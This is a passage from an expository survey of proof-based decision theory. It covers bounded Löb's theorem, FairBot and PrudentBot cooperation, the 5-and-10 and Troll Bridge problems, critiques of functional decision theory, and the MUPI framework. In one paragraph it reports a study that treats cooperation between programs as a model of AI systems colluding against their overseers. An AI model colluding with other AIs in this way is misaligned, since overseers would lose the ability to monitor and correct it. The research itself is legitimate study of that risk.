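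Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be true but doubted that it applied to real programs. PA has non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one, and if the theorem's threshold were one of these, no program that anyone could run would reach it. A claim made inside PA that a threshold exists could refer to such a number, but Critch's theorem makes the claim outside PA, in a statement about PA, so its threshold is an ordinary number. The objection therefore seems to fail, though the threshold could still be impractically large.

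The theorem's proof, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, contained a mistake that nobody reported for years. In 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine asked AI models to draft and audit a list of open problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof and proposed a repair. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI safety* that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

Proof assistants have since made this part of the subject more secure. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benja Fallenstein checked several versions of the ordinary Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant related to Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) later added a Lean library of nine programs that reason about each other by bounded proof search. An AI pipeline then reproved 40 of the library's 45 results about how the programs act against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion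 in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) went further and built the proof system itself in Lean, including the length of every proof. People wrote the definitions and statements, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code.

About 96,000 of those lines concern step 2 of Löb's argument, in which PA checks one of its own proofs. Critch had assumed that the length of the check grows at most in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, and showed that it is enough. Two bounded FairBots therefore cooperate for all sufficiently large k, without any unproved assumption about the proof system.

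The formalization also corrected and extended Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), a collection of puzzles about such programs. One puzzle was how bounded FairBot plays against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates, for every k.

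For large k, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" will defect against every opponent, including CooperateBot. The 2022 paper wrongly had it cooperating with CooperateBot. If the program finds a proof of that sentence, it defects, which makes the "if" part false and the whole sentence true. By the bounded Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists for large k.

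PrudentBot is harder to bound. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to bounded agents "with the right parameters". To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the unbounded version uses the extra axiom to do this. If every search has the same limit k, PrudentBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that another search of length k finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof would also give PA an unusually short proof that it has no contradiction of length about k. It is an open problem whether such a short proof exists. If it does not, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other. A much larger limit for the second search might restore the 2014 result, but the question remains open when all searches share one limit. For a set of twelve programs, Duclaux and colleagues decided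 69 of the 78 pairings and reduced the other nine to questions of this kind.

The required size of k is also an open question. Levine asks for an explicit polynomial bound, which would show whether the cooperation is computationally feasible.

None of these proofs shows that real AI systems will behave like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, citing the artificial assumption that agents can reliably exchange source code. Duclaux and colleagues loosened that assumption by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. In one of their simulations, the population always defected when programs could resolve 47% of their uncertainty about whom they were facing, and always cooperated at 48%. They treat such cooperation as a model of AI systems colluding against their overseers,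 but say that much work remains to connect toy programs with large neural networks.

### The 5 and 10 problem

An agent that chooses by proof also has to prove things about itself, and Löb's theorem can then lead it to choose badly. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and keeps what it takes. In the informal version in LessWrong's *5-and-10*, the agent reasons that it always takes the larger amount, so if it takes the $5, $5 must be the larger amount, and so it should take the $5.

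To make this exact, let U be the payoff and let S be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

Program A to take $5 if PA proves S, and otherwise to take $10.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then A takes $5.
2. A receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A does not take $10, so the second half has a false "if" part. Logic counts any such statement as true.
4. PA can follow these steps, so it proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.

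The agent finds the proof and takes $5. PA has proved nothing false. The sentence "If A takes $10, it gets $0" is true because A never takes $10, and A never takes $10 because it has proved that sentence. Writers on the subject call such a proof spurious.

A reader objected in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that such an agent is hard-coded to look for one peculiar sentence. The reader also thought that people were using "the agent proves S" to mean either that S has some proof in PA or that the agent's own search finds one. If an agent instead searches for any provable pair of payoffs and acts on the first it finds, it may find the sensible pair first and take $10. S is then false and has no proof. The argument shows only that spurious proofs can mislead some agents, not that they mislead every agent that searches for proofs.

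Slepnev had already given a more natural example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, after Fallenstein pointed out the danger informally and two other readers asked for a formal version. The agent in this example receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works the problem out for itself. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid proof that leads it to the worse action, so even a competent proof-checker can make this mistake.

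Two models of updateless decision theory avoid the mistake. Slepnev's halting-oracle model gives the agent an oracle that determines whether any given program halts. The oracle can also determine whether a statement is provable, because a program that searches for a proof of the statement halts exactly when one exists. Before comparing payoffs, the agent follows the "chicken rule". It checks for each action whether PA proves that it won't take that action, and if so, it takes the action at once.

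Suppose PA proved that A gets $0 if it takes $10. PA also proves, from the rules of the game, that A gets $10 if it takes $10. PA would therefore prove that A does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make A take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only truths, no such spurious proof exists, and the chicken rule never applies.

The modal model replaces the oracle with formulas of provability logic, so one can calculate the agent's action in the same way as the outcome of a match between FairBots. The agent considers claims of the form "if A does this, U is that much", starting with the highest payoff, and acts on the first one that PA proves. It can't be misled by a false proof of a high payoff, because it would take the action and the theorem would be false, which is impossible if PA is sound. A spurious proof that an action pays badly doesn't affect its choice,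 because it will already have acted on a proof of a higher payoff. In the 5 and 10 problem, the agent takes the $10 because PA proves that taking it yields $10. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes nearly the same rule and notes that PA can't prove which action this agent will take, because PA can't prove that no proof of a higher payoff exists.

There is a proven way to stop an agent from taking the $5, but it doesn't settle what the agent *should* suppose about the action it won't take. A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argued that the whole problem comes from using the "if" of logic as a substitute for a counterfactual "if". On that view, spurious proofs are an unsurprising limitation of a clever shortcut. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes that the agent should instead consider copies of itself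 that are forced to take each action. This easily handles the choice between $5 and $10. But a forced copy is a different program from the agent, so the proposal needs a further rule for cases in which others predict the agent by reading its code.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* puts pressure on the repaired agents. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", which in the first version means that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

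- The agent crosses and PA is consistent: +10
- The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent: −10
- The agent stays: 0

In a simplified version, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields +10 and otherwise stays. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

1. Suppose X has a proof and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields +10. Together with X, this lets PA prove that the agent does not cross.
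3. PA can also check that the agent has the proof it needs, and so prove that the agent does cross.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent concludes that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. Demski's post skips the details of step 3, but a commenter who got stuck there worked them out and posted the missing lines. The level calculation gives the same result.

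| Level | What the agent does | Payoff | Is X true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crosses | −10 | yes |
| 1 and above | stays | 0 | yes, because the agent does not cross |

X is true at every level, so PA can prove it. But the agent crosses only at level 0, where everything is provable, including contradictions. If PA is consistent, a program that always crosses, without proving anything, earns 10.

The people who argued over this proof accepted it but disagreed about whether the agent was reasoning badly. One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is safe and therefore that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can prove, so I had better stay. Another pointed out that anyone who has read the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, so the agent is right about what kind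 of agent it is. It demands certainty about its own logic, and it isn't the agent's fault that such certainty is unavailable. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory go further and accept that the agent's action controls whether PA is consistent. They regard the troll's test as unfair.

Demski objected to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, and to its reasoning as though stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski did not object to the refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof cannot show that the bridge is safe. Demski compared the agent's reasoning to the smoking lesion problem, where a simple evidential agent gives up a harmless habit because the habit would be evidence of something bad. A commenter who shared Demski's view said that the agent's suppositions were right for an observer but wrong for the agent while it was still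 deciding.

A long exchange about chess narrowed the disagreement. Demski had argued that a player shouldn't reject a queen sacrifice by reasoning that only bad players sacrifice queens and a bad player would bungle the follow-up. The other commenter replied that someone who plays badly on some days might sensibly reason like that. Demski agreed, but maintained that the reasoning is crazy if the move looks bad *only* because the player expects to bungle the follow-up, and the player expects to bungle it only because the move looks bad. Demski accepted that the proof-based agent might be closer to the case where the reasoning is sensible, and based the argument on a version with probabilities.

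In that version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything that logic refutes and normally takes the action with the higher expected utility. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule. An agent that assigned this a 1% chance would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8, compared with 0 for staying, so it should cross.

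The agent does not cross. Suppose it has proved that crossing yields −10. It would then never cross to maximize expected utility, so if it crosses, the chicken rule must be responsible, and the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. The size of the loss hardly matters, since the agent would refuse a near-certain 10 even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. This refusal is much harder to defend as caution, because the agent no longer needs certainty before it acts.

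One commenter thought that an agent unsure about logic would avoid the problem, since it needs only a favourable estimate to cross the bridge. Demski answered that such an agent still believes a proof once it has seen one. According to Demski, even an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument and never cross again. The post omits the proof of that claim.

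Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, or erase the thought afterwards. Demski objected that the proof is short, while an agent must think for some time before its beliefs are worth acting on. A rule for stopping at the right moment would itself be a decision theory, and nobody had supplied one.

Demski preferred agents that learn from experience what each action leads to. An agent that has crossed many such bridges safely would expect to cross the next one safely. The same commenter offered a proof that this agent would fail too. Demski pointed out a step that didn't follow, and the commenter agreed. But the commenter still worried that, to cross, the agent would have to expect a good outcome even if it could prove a bad one. Demski accepted this as a drawback of the solution. The commenter doubted that anyone could rely on such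 an agent in other situations.

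## Functional decision theory: a theory whose central term is undefined

The agents in the last examples went wrong when they reasoned about actions they were not going to take. Functional decision theory relies on such reasoning in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in 2017 as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. It became popular on LessWrong, but academic decision theorists have mostly rejected it. The two groups argue about three things at once: what the theory recommends, whether following its recommendations is rational, and whether a decision theory should judge single acts, lasting dispositions or designs for agents.

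### The rule and its graph

A causal agent asks what would happen if it performed a certain act. A functional agent asks what would happen if the mathematical function it uses to make decisions returned a certain output. Each describes the world with a probability distribution P and a graph G, whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Let x be what the agent has observed and V the utility it ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules as

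CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ gives the action a that makes it largest. The `do` operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable directly and recomputes only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

The causal agent varies its physical act, and the functional agent varies the output of its decision function. The causal agent also updates its beliefs on the observation x, while the functional agent uses x only to pick out which output to vary, namely the function's output on x. This is why the functional agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. FDT appears on both sides of its own equation, but the rule is not circular, because the agent's model needs a name for the output, not its value,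 and programs can refer to their own code.

For the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the functional agent's graph looks like this:

```
decision function ---> act -----------------> payoff
        |                                       ^
        +------------> prediction ---> box B ---+
```

Setting the function's output to "one box" changes both the act and the prediction. Box B is then 99% likely to be full, and the agent compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, as an evidential agent does. The causal agent's graph has much the same shape, with a predisposition in place of the decision function. But the causal agent intervenes on the act, which has no arrow to the prediction, so it takes both boxes.

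The functional agent's answer therefore depends on the arrow from the decision function to the prediction. The arrow represents a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They define it as follows: when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and choosing a green one would not have changed the colour of the other. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning. The lesion in the smoking problem does not model anybody, so the functional agent draws no arrow to it, assigns itself the same chance of cancer whether or not it smokes, and smokes.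 It can thus take one box and also smoke, a combination that neither standard theory recommends.

Yudkowsky and Soares placed these arrows by judgement. They wanted an operator `true(φ)` that revises the agent's beliefs to fit the supposition that a mathematical sentence φ is true, but did not know how to define one, so their rule requires someone to supply the graph. Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and say it is unclear whether Pearl's framework can solve it. The theory is fully formal for someone who already has the graph, but semi-formal for someone who has only a description of the problem in words, and in that case the undefined term determines the answer.

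### Supposing that a function had a different output

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The paper had already been revised once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published part of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, along with his reasons for thinking the theory wrong.

One of Schwarz's complaints was that the paper makes two different claims. In many passages, the agent seems to ask what would happen if it took one box. On that reading, Schwarz argued, functional decision theory is a version of causal decision theory with unusual assumptions about what would happen, since several founders of causal decision theory also valued an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Other passages rule that reading out. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. Functional decision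 theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Most of the value of refusing therefore comes from situations in which the agent receives no threat and so refuses nothing. Schwarz recommended dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and saying throughout that the agent supposes that the theory itself gives a certain output. The paper's equation already has this form, so this part of the dispute was about the prose.

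Such a supposition is harder to spell out because it is a logical counterfactual. Mathematicians who argue by contradiction accept whatever follows from a false supposition. Schwarz pointed out that if a functional agent does the same, it can conclude that if its function recommended two boxes, box B would hold a round square. The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals gives the same result. It evaluates a conditional at the nearest possible worlds where the "if" part is true, and counts the conditional as true when there are no such worlds.

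Schwarz also doubted that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. If the agent supposes that the function has an output it does not in fact have, but stays certain of basic arithmetic, it is certain of premises that imply its supposition is false. This violates the laws of probability. It undermines the paper's claim that functional decision theory is covered by a theorem of James Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on rational preference. And if supposing a different output in this problem also changes the function's outputs in other problems, the agent might choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

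Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that a functional agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor's guess would change. Their comparison with mathematicians who suppose a conjecture false is imperfect, because the mathematicians don't yet know whether it is false. A functional agent that has worked out that it will take one box must still be able to suppose that its function outputs "both".

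The philosopher Will MacAskill made the fullest public case against the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He argued that a world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336 would have radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, so an agent who imagined the nearest such world would not be imagining boxes of money. Without an account of such counterfactuals, he wrote, the theory is a "promissory note".

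Abram Demski replied in comments on MacAskill's draft that logical induction provides something like probabilities without requiring certainty about every logical consequence, which partly addresses the worry about coherence. But Demski added that researchers had so far used it only to define a kind of conditioning, closer in spirit to evidential decision theory, and not the counterfactual that functional decision theory needs. Demski called the missing definition "a grave difficulty" and said it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

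Demski thought that no other approach could. He argued that if physics is mathematics, then questions about what would happen if a body moved differently are also questions about mathematical facts. Another commenter answered that one can change the state of a dynamical system at a given moment and calculate what follows, so causal counterfactuals have a definite meaning even if the change violates a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. A second example has held up better. An evidential agent who is certain that it will take both boxes cannot condition on taking one, because that event has probability zero. The evidential rule in the 2017 paper excludes such acts, so this agent takes both boxes merely because it was sure it would.

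Demski also described two toy models in which the theory is well specified, with no undefined counterfactuals. One is the provability-logic version of updateless decision theory, which defines possible actions by what the agent can and cannot prove. The other is a single-player game tree with stated probabilities for every chance event, where the player chooses the policy with the highest average payoff from the start. Demski found it "a bit awkward" to call these examples of functional decision theory, because the name is an umbrella term for several theories but also suggests one particular theory with graphs, which the provability version does not use. Demski said the vagueness was partly deliberate. A critic of the printed equation and a defender of the umbrella term may therefore be discussing different theories.

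### Which systems compute the same function?

A predictor could forecast people's choices without modeling their reasoning, for example by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, an agent following it would then treat the link between its choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thought most ways of predicting people are like this, so a theory designed to justify one-boxing would rarely do so.

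Several commenters accepted this verdict, since turning down $1,000 does not make an English person Scottish. Demski was less sure, and considered a case in which 10% of Scots, including the agent, grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If the agent's decision function had a different output, the others who grew up with the tale might choose differently too, and this might affect what the predictor expects of Scots.

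With the usual amounts in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better if it raises the probability that box B is full by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Two defenders of functional decision theory who disagree slightly about the influence of a fairy tale can therefore reach opposite recommendations, and the theory has no procedure for deciding between them.

MacAskill also imagined a lesion that grows more complicated, step by step, until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. Commenters replied that every theory has such jumps. A traveller choosing between two hotels will switch at some point if the price of one keeps rising. This is a good reply if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, because the advice then switches where the two options are equally good, as it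 does with the hotels. If dependence is all or nothing, the tiny change moves the advantage of one-boxing from minus $1,000 to plus $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors in the predictor's model weaken the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that it comes in degrees. But they define it only for systems that compute the same function.

MacAskill questioned that phrase with an example of two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. Asked for 6,288 + 1,048, it displays −7,336. It may be adding the numbers and then reversing the sign of the answer, or it may simply be adding, if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill concluded that there is no fact about which function a machine computes until someone interprets its inputs and outputs.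 If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor's simulation ran the same function as the agent, and the agent should take one box under one interpretation and two under another.

A commenter answered that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning a translation matches them step for step, and that this is all the theory needs. If a French simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the agent can read that as "two boxes". The problem determines which translation is relevant, since the predictor must interpret the output somehow before she fills the box. A 2026 reply gave a similar argument as a proof. Suppose twins run on programs written in two languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. One can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does. A twin that assumes its own program cooperates can then infer that the other twin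 will too.

These replies address the calculators but not the general problem. As MacAskill noted, most accounts say that a physical system computes a function if some mapping links its states to the steps of the computation, and there are a great many mappings. Some process in the US economy might match the agent's decision function, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy every time it considered a different box. To include the French simulation but exclude the economy, the theory needs a rule about which mappings count. Demski agreed that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, but thought that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on facts about which computations are running.

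### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case avoids most of these difficulties because the prediction in it comes from a simulation. A person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the person would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The person is the last one in the universe and will never face another predictor, so they gain nothing by setting an example. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking Left.

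Commenters noticed that the description doesn't say what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, the simulated person would take Left, which is free. A real person who sees a bomb must then be facing the predictor's rare mistake, and her prediction didn't depend on how they respond to a bomb. They should take Right, which is also what updateless decision theory recommends. Left is recommended only if the predictor was predicting how the person would respond to a visible bomb. A forum post from July 2026 rewrote the case to say this explicitly, and replaced the $100 charge with hours of cleaning up glitter.

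Read MacAskill's own case in the same way, with its $100 charge, and let L be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Before the predictor has done anything, the average costs of the two policies are:

- Take Left on seeing a bomb: L ÷ 10²⁴
- Take Right on seeing a bomb: almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the cheaper policy unless L is more than about $10²⁶. Someone who set L that high would pay $100 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning, and few people behave that way. So on that reading, MacAskill was right about what the theory recommends for people with ordinary attitudes to risk, and its defenders generally accept the recommendation.

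FDT's defenders disagree with MacAskill about whether taking Left is rational. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Taking Left violates this principle because the person can see the bomb there. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet he had a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing, then calls the bet foolish. In Demski's view, whoever states a decision problem should also specify how agents get into it, and should judge agents on how they do across all the cases that setup can produce. By that standard, people disposed to take Left do well, because they almost never find a bomb there.

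MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs has an awkward consequence in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she expects them to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the payment, but she judges people's intentions with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. If the driver's error rate is the same for everyone, people who would pay lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and people who would not pay lose $990,000. But someone who has reached the city is certain that paying would only cost them $1,000, so under Guaranteed Payoffs they should keep the money. Causal and evidential agents would keep it, so the driver usually leaves them to die.

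Another commenter gives an example that involves no danger. A predictor offers people a bet on a coin toss in which they win two dollars or lose one, but she pays winners only if she expects they would have paid her had they lost. If her predictions are perfect, people who would pay gain an average of 50 cents per toss. But someone who has just lost is certain to be a dollar better off by refusing to pay.

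Causal theorists can accept all these figures. They agree that it is useful to be disposed to pay the driver, but deny that paying is rational once the passenger has arrived. Schwarz applies the same reasoning to a blackmail victim who could escape ruin by paying a dollar, and calls refusing to pay insane. He also admits that this isn't much of an objection: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

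In the discussion of Bomb, two commenters did agree that a selfish person who hadn't committed to Left beforehand would be rational to take Right. The first pointed out that if the simulation also saw a bomb, the person looking at it can't be sure they aren't the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves, whichever of the two they are, might reason that a simulation has nothing to lose, while a real person who takes Left will burn, which favours Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of self-centred preference, because its utility function doesn't mark which person in a history of the world is "me". The second commenter said that such a person would still want to commit to Left before looking, and the first granted this. The first thought that the problem mattered more for humans than for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to build AI systems with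 selfish values.

### Acts, dispositions and designs

The main argument for functional decision theory is that agents who follow it obtain more utility. MacAskill found several meanings of this claim in the paper: the utility of agents who follow the theory, average results when a dilemma recurs, results in practice, and results in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He distinguished a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early, than by thinking about checkmate on every move. Causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts. If functional decision theory is advice about which procedure to run, it addresses a different question. The best procedure depends on the agent's surroundings, so functional decision theory would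 be a bad one in a world that burned its followers at the stake.

Both critics suggested other ways to get the theory's benefits. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory separately to everything, including acts, characters and rules. It can then be right to defect in a particular prisoner's dilemma and also to become the sort of person who cooperates. Schwarz would keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. In his version of the dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, and so adds the two sentences together. If her clone stays silent, the total is two years if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse, and the argument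 requires no impossible supposition. Schwarz's agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but this doesn't trouble him because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

Schwarz also denied that functional agents always do better over a lifetime. In a case he calls Procreation, someone knows that having children would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would much rather exist in misery than not at all. The theory therefore recommends having children, and they lead a worse life than a causal agent would. This verdict, like the others, depends on an arrow in the graph, here from the decision function to the father's choice. If he chose on some other basis, the theory recommends against having children.

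Demski rejected MacAskill's distinction between the best theory to install in an agent and the correct standard for judging an act. Demski argued that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best acts. In his view, causal and evidential agents fail this test because in many problems they would choose to install functional decision theory in themselves for future use, while a functional agent would keep its own theory. MacAskill's distinction already allows him to reply that a theory can be the best one to install without being the correct standard for an act.

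Demski also made the claim about utility exact by taking it to mean that the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill objected that someone who once thought they preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since found they like hummus better, shouldn't order avocado because of an old prior. Demski answered that "order whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, and that it has higher expected utility than "always order avocado" under that same prior. This answers the objection, but the standard it relies on is that of updateless decision theory. Demski conceded that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" by not including a simple setting in which its claim is exact, and mostly did not endorse the claim that functional decision theory does better where the two theories differ.

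### The argument resumes in 2026

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay argues that the theory is too underspecified to recommend anything, and that its supposed recommendations are terrible. The second criticism is best read as being about what the theory's defenders say it recommends. Much of the argument comes from MacAskill and Schwarz, but the essay also tests some ways of specifying the theory more fully.

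The most obvious repair is for the agent to calculate how much money it would expect to have if it learned that its algorithm was going to output "one box". This replaces the impossible supposition with ordinary evidence, which makes the theory a form of evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor bases its prediction on a test for the gene. The repaired theory recommends taking one box, although the agent's decision has no effect on its genes. It also recommends that people who might have the smoking lesion not smoke, the result functional decision theory was supposed to avoid.

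A second repair counts the evidence only when it concerns the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion is not an algorithm, so the agent smokes again. But suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion, and damages the health of those who have it while making them more likely to smoke. The agent then gives up smoking, because another algorithm is involved. The June essay concludes that the theory needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that does not reduce to correlation between their outputs and is not affected by irrelevant resemblances, such as a shared taste in jokes. Its author doubts that one exists.

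Some respondents argued that causal decision theory has the same gap. Pearl's account is arguably circular about what an intervention fundamentally is, and accounts based on the nearest possible world need a fact about which world is nearest. This is a fair point about foundations, but the theories still differ in practice, because researchers routinely test causal graphs by experiment and nobody has described an experiment that would test a graph of subjunctive dependence. Another respondent described the essay's claim that decision theory is about wise decisions, and not about how to program an AI, as winning by definition.

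The forum post that rewrote Bomb conceded that definition in an attempt to end the stalemate. It proposed that LessWrong's writers had never been doing decision theory and should call their subject "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that it can help to commit oneself in advance, for instance to ignoring blackmail. A person could therefore commit now to acting in every future problem as they would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand. According to the post, this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory without claiming that burning to death is rational or that choices alter the past. The author, who doesn't personally prefer this framing, compares keeping such a commitment to loyalty towards one's past self.

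The proposal would let both sides agree about Bomb. The person has reason to make the commitment, and it no longer matters much whether keeping it is called "rational". But a commitment made today can't influence a prediction made yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares had noted that a causal agent would adopt the new policy only for future predictors. It would still take both boxes from a predictor who had already studied it. According to the post, almost nobody has yet been predicted accurately enough for this to matter. The post also acknowledges that people still need the right counterfactuals to know what to commit to when they face someone similar but not identical to themselves. It therefore addresses the argument about acts and dispositions but leaves subjunctive dependence undefined.

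### MUPI: a definition, but of something else

Some forum readers have looked for that missing definition in MUPI, a framework that researchers mostly at Google described in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). MUPI replaces the impossible supposition with uncertainty about which universe the agent is in.

A universe, written λ, is a probability distribution over complete sequences of the agent's actions and percepts (its observations and rewards). It describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else does. The agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ) and predicts with the weighted mixture

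ρ = Σ w(λ) λ

The agent updates the weights using both what it perceives and what it does. To find a best response, one first extracts from ρ the probability of each percept given the history so far and the next action. One then combines those probabilities with each policy the agent might follow and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, discounted over time. This requires ρ to give every possible history a probability above zero, a condition the paper calls a "grain of uncertainty". The condition prevents the division by zero that arises when an evidential agent is certain of its own choice.

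A one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents shows the difference from causal reasoning. With the paper's rewards, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.45 to a universe in which both cooperate, 0.45 to one in which both defect, and 0.10 to one in which each chooses at random. If it conditions on its own cooperation, the probability that the other cooperates is (0.45 + 0.025) ÷ 0.5 = 0.95. If it conditions on its own defection, that probability is 0.05.

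| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Updating on its own action | 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 | 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 |
| Not updating on its own action | 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.00 |

The MUPI agent uses the first row and cooperates, while a causal agent uses the second and defects. The paper notes that its agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. An agent only has to be unsure which program it is, and does not have to imagine that a program returned something other than what it returns.

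The framework also defines a quantity that resembles subjunctive dependence. Split a universe λ into the agent's policy π and the environment ν, which includes any other agents. The degree of functional similarity is

S(λ, w) = log [ w(λ) ÷ (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

S is zero when the agent's beliefs about itself and about the environment are independent. If the agent is sure that its twin will do whatever it does, and thinks they are equally likely to cooperate or defect, then S = log(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or one bit. When S is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like a conventional agent that treats itself as separate from the world. The MUPI paper also proves that a certain kind of prior favouring simple universes always links the two sets of beliefs, roughly because two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones.

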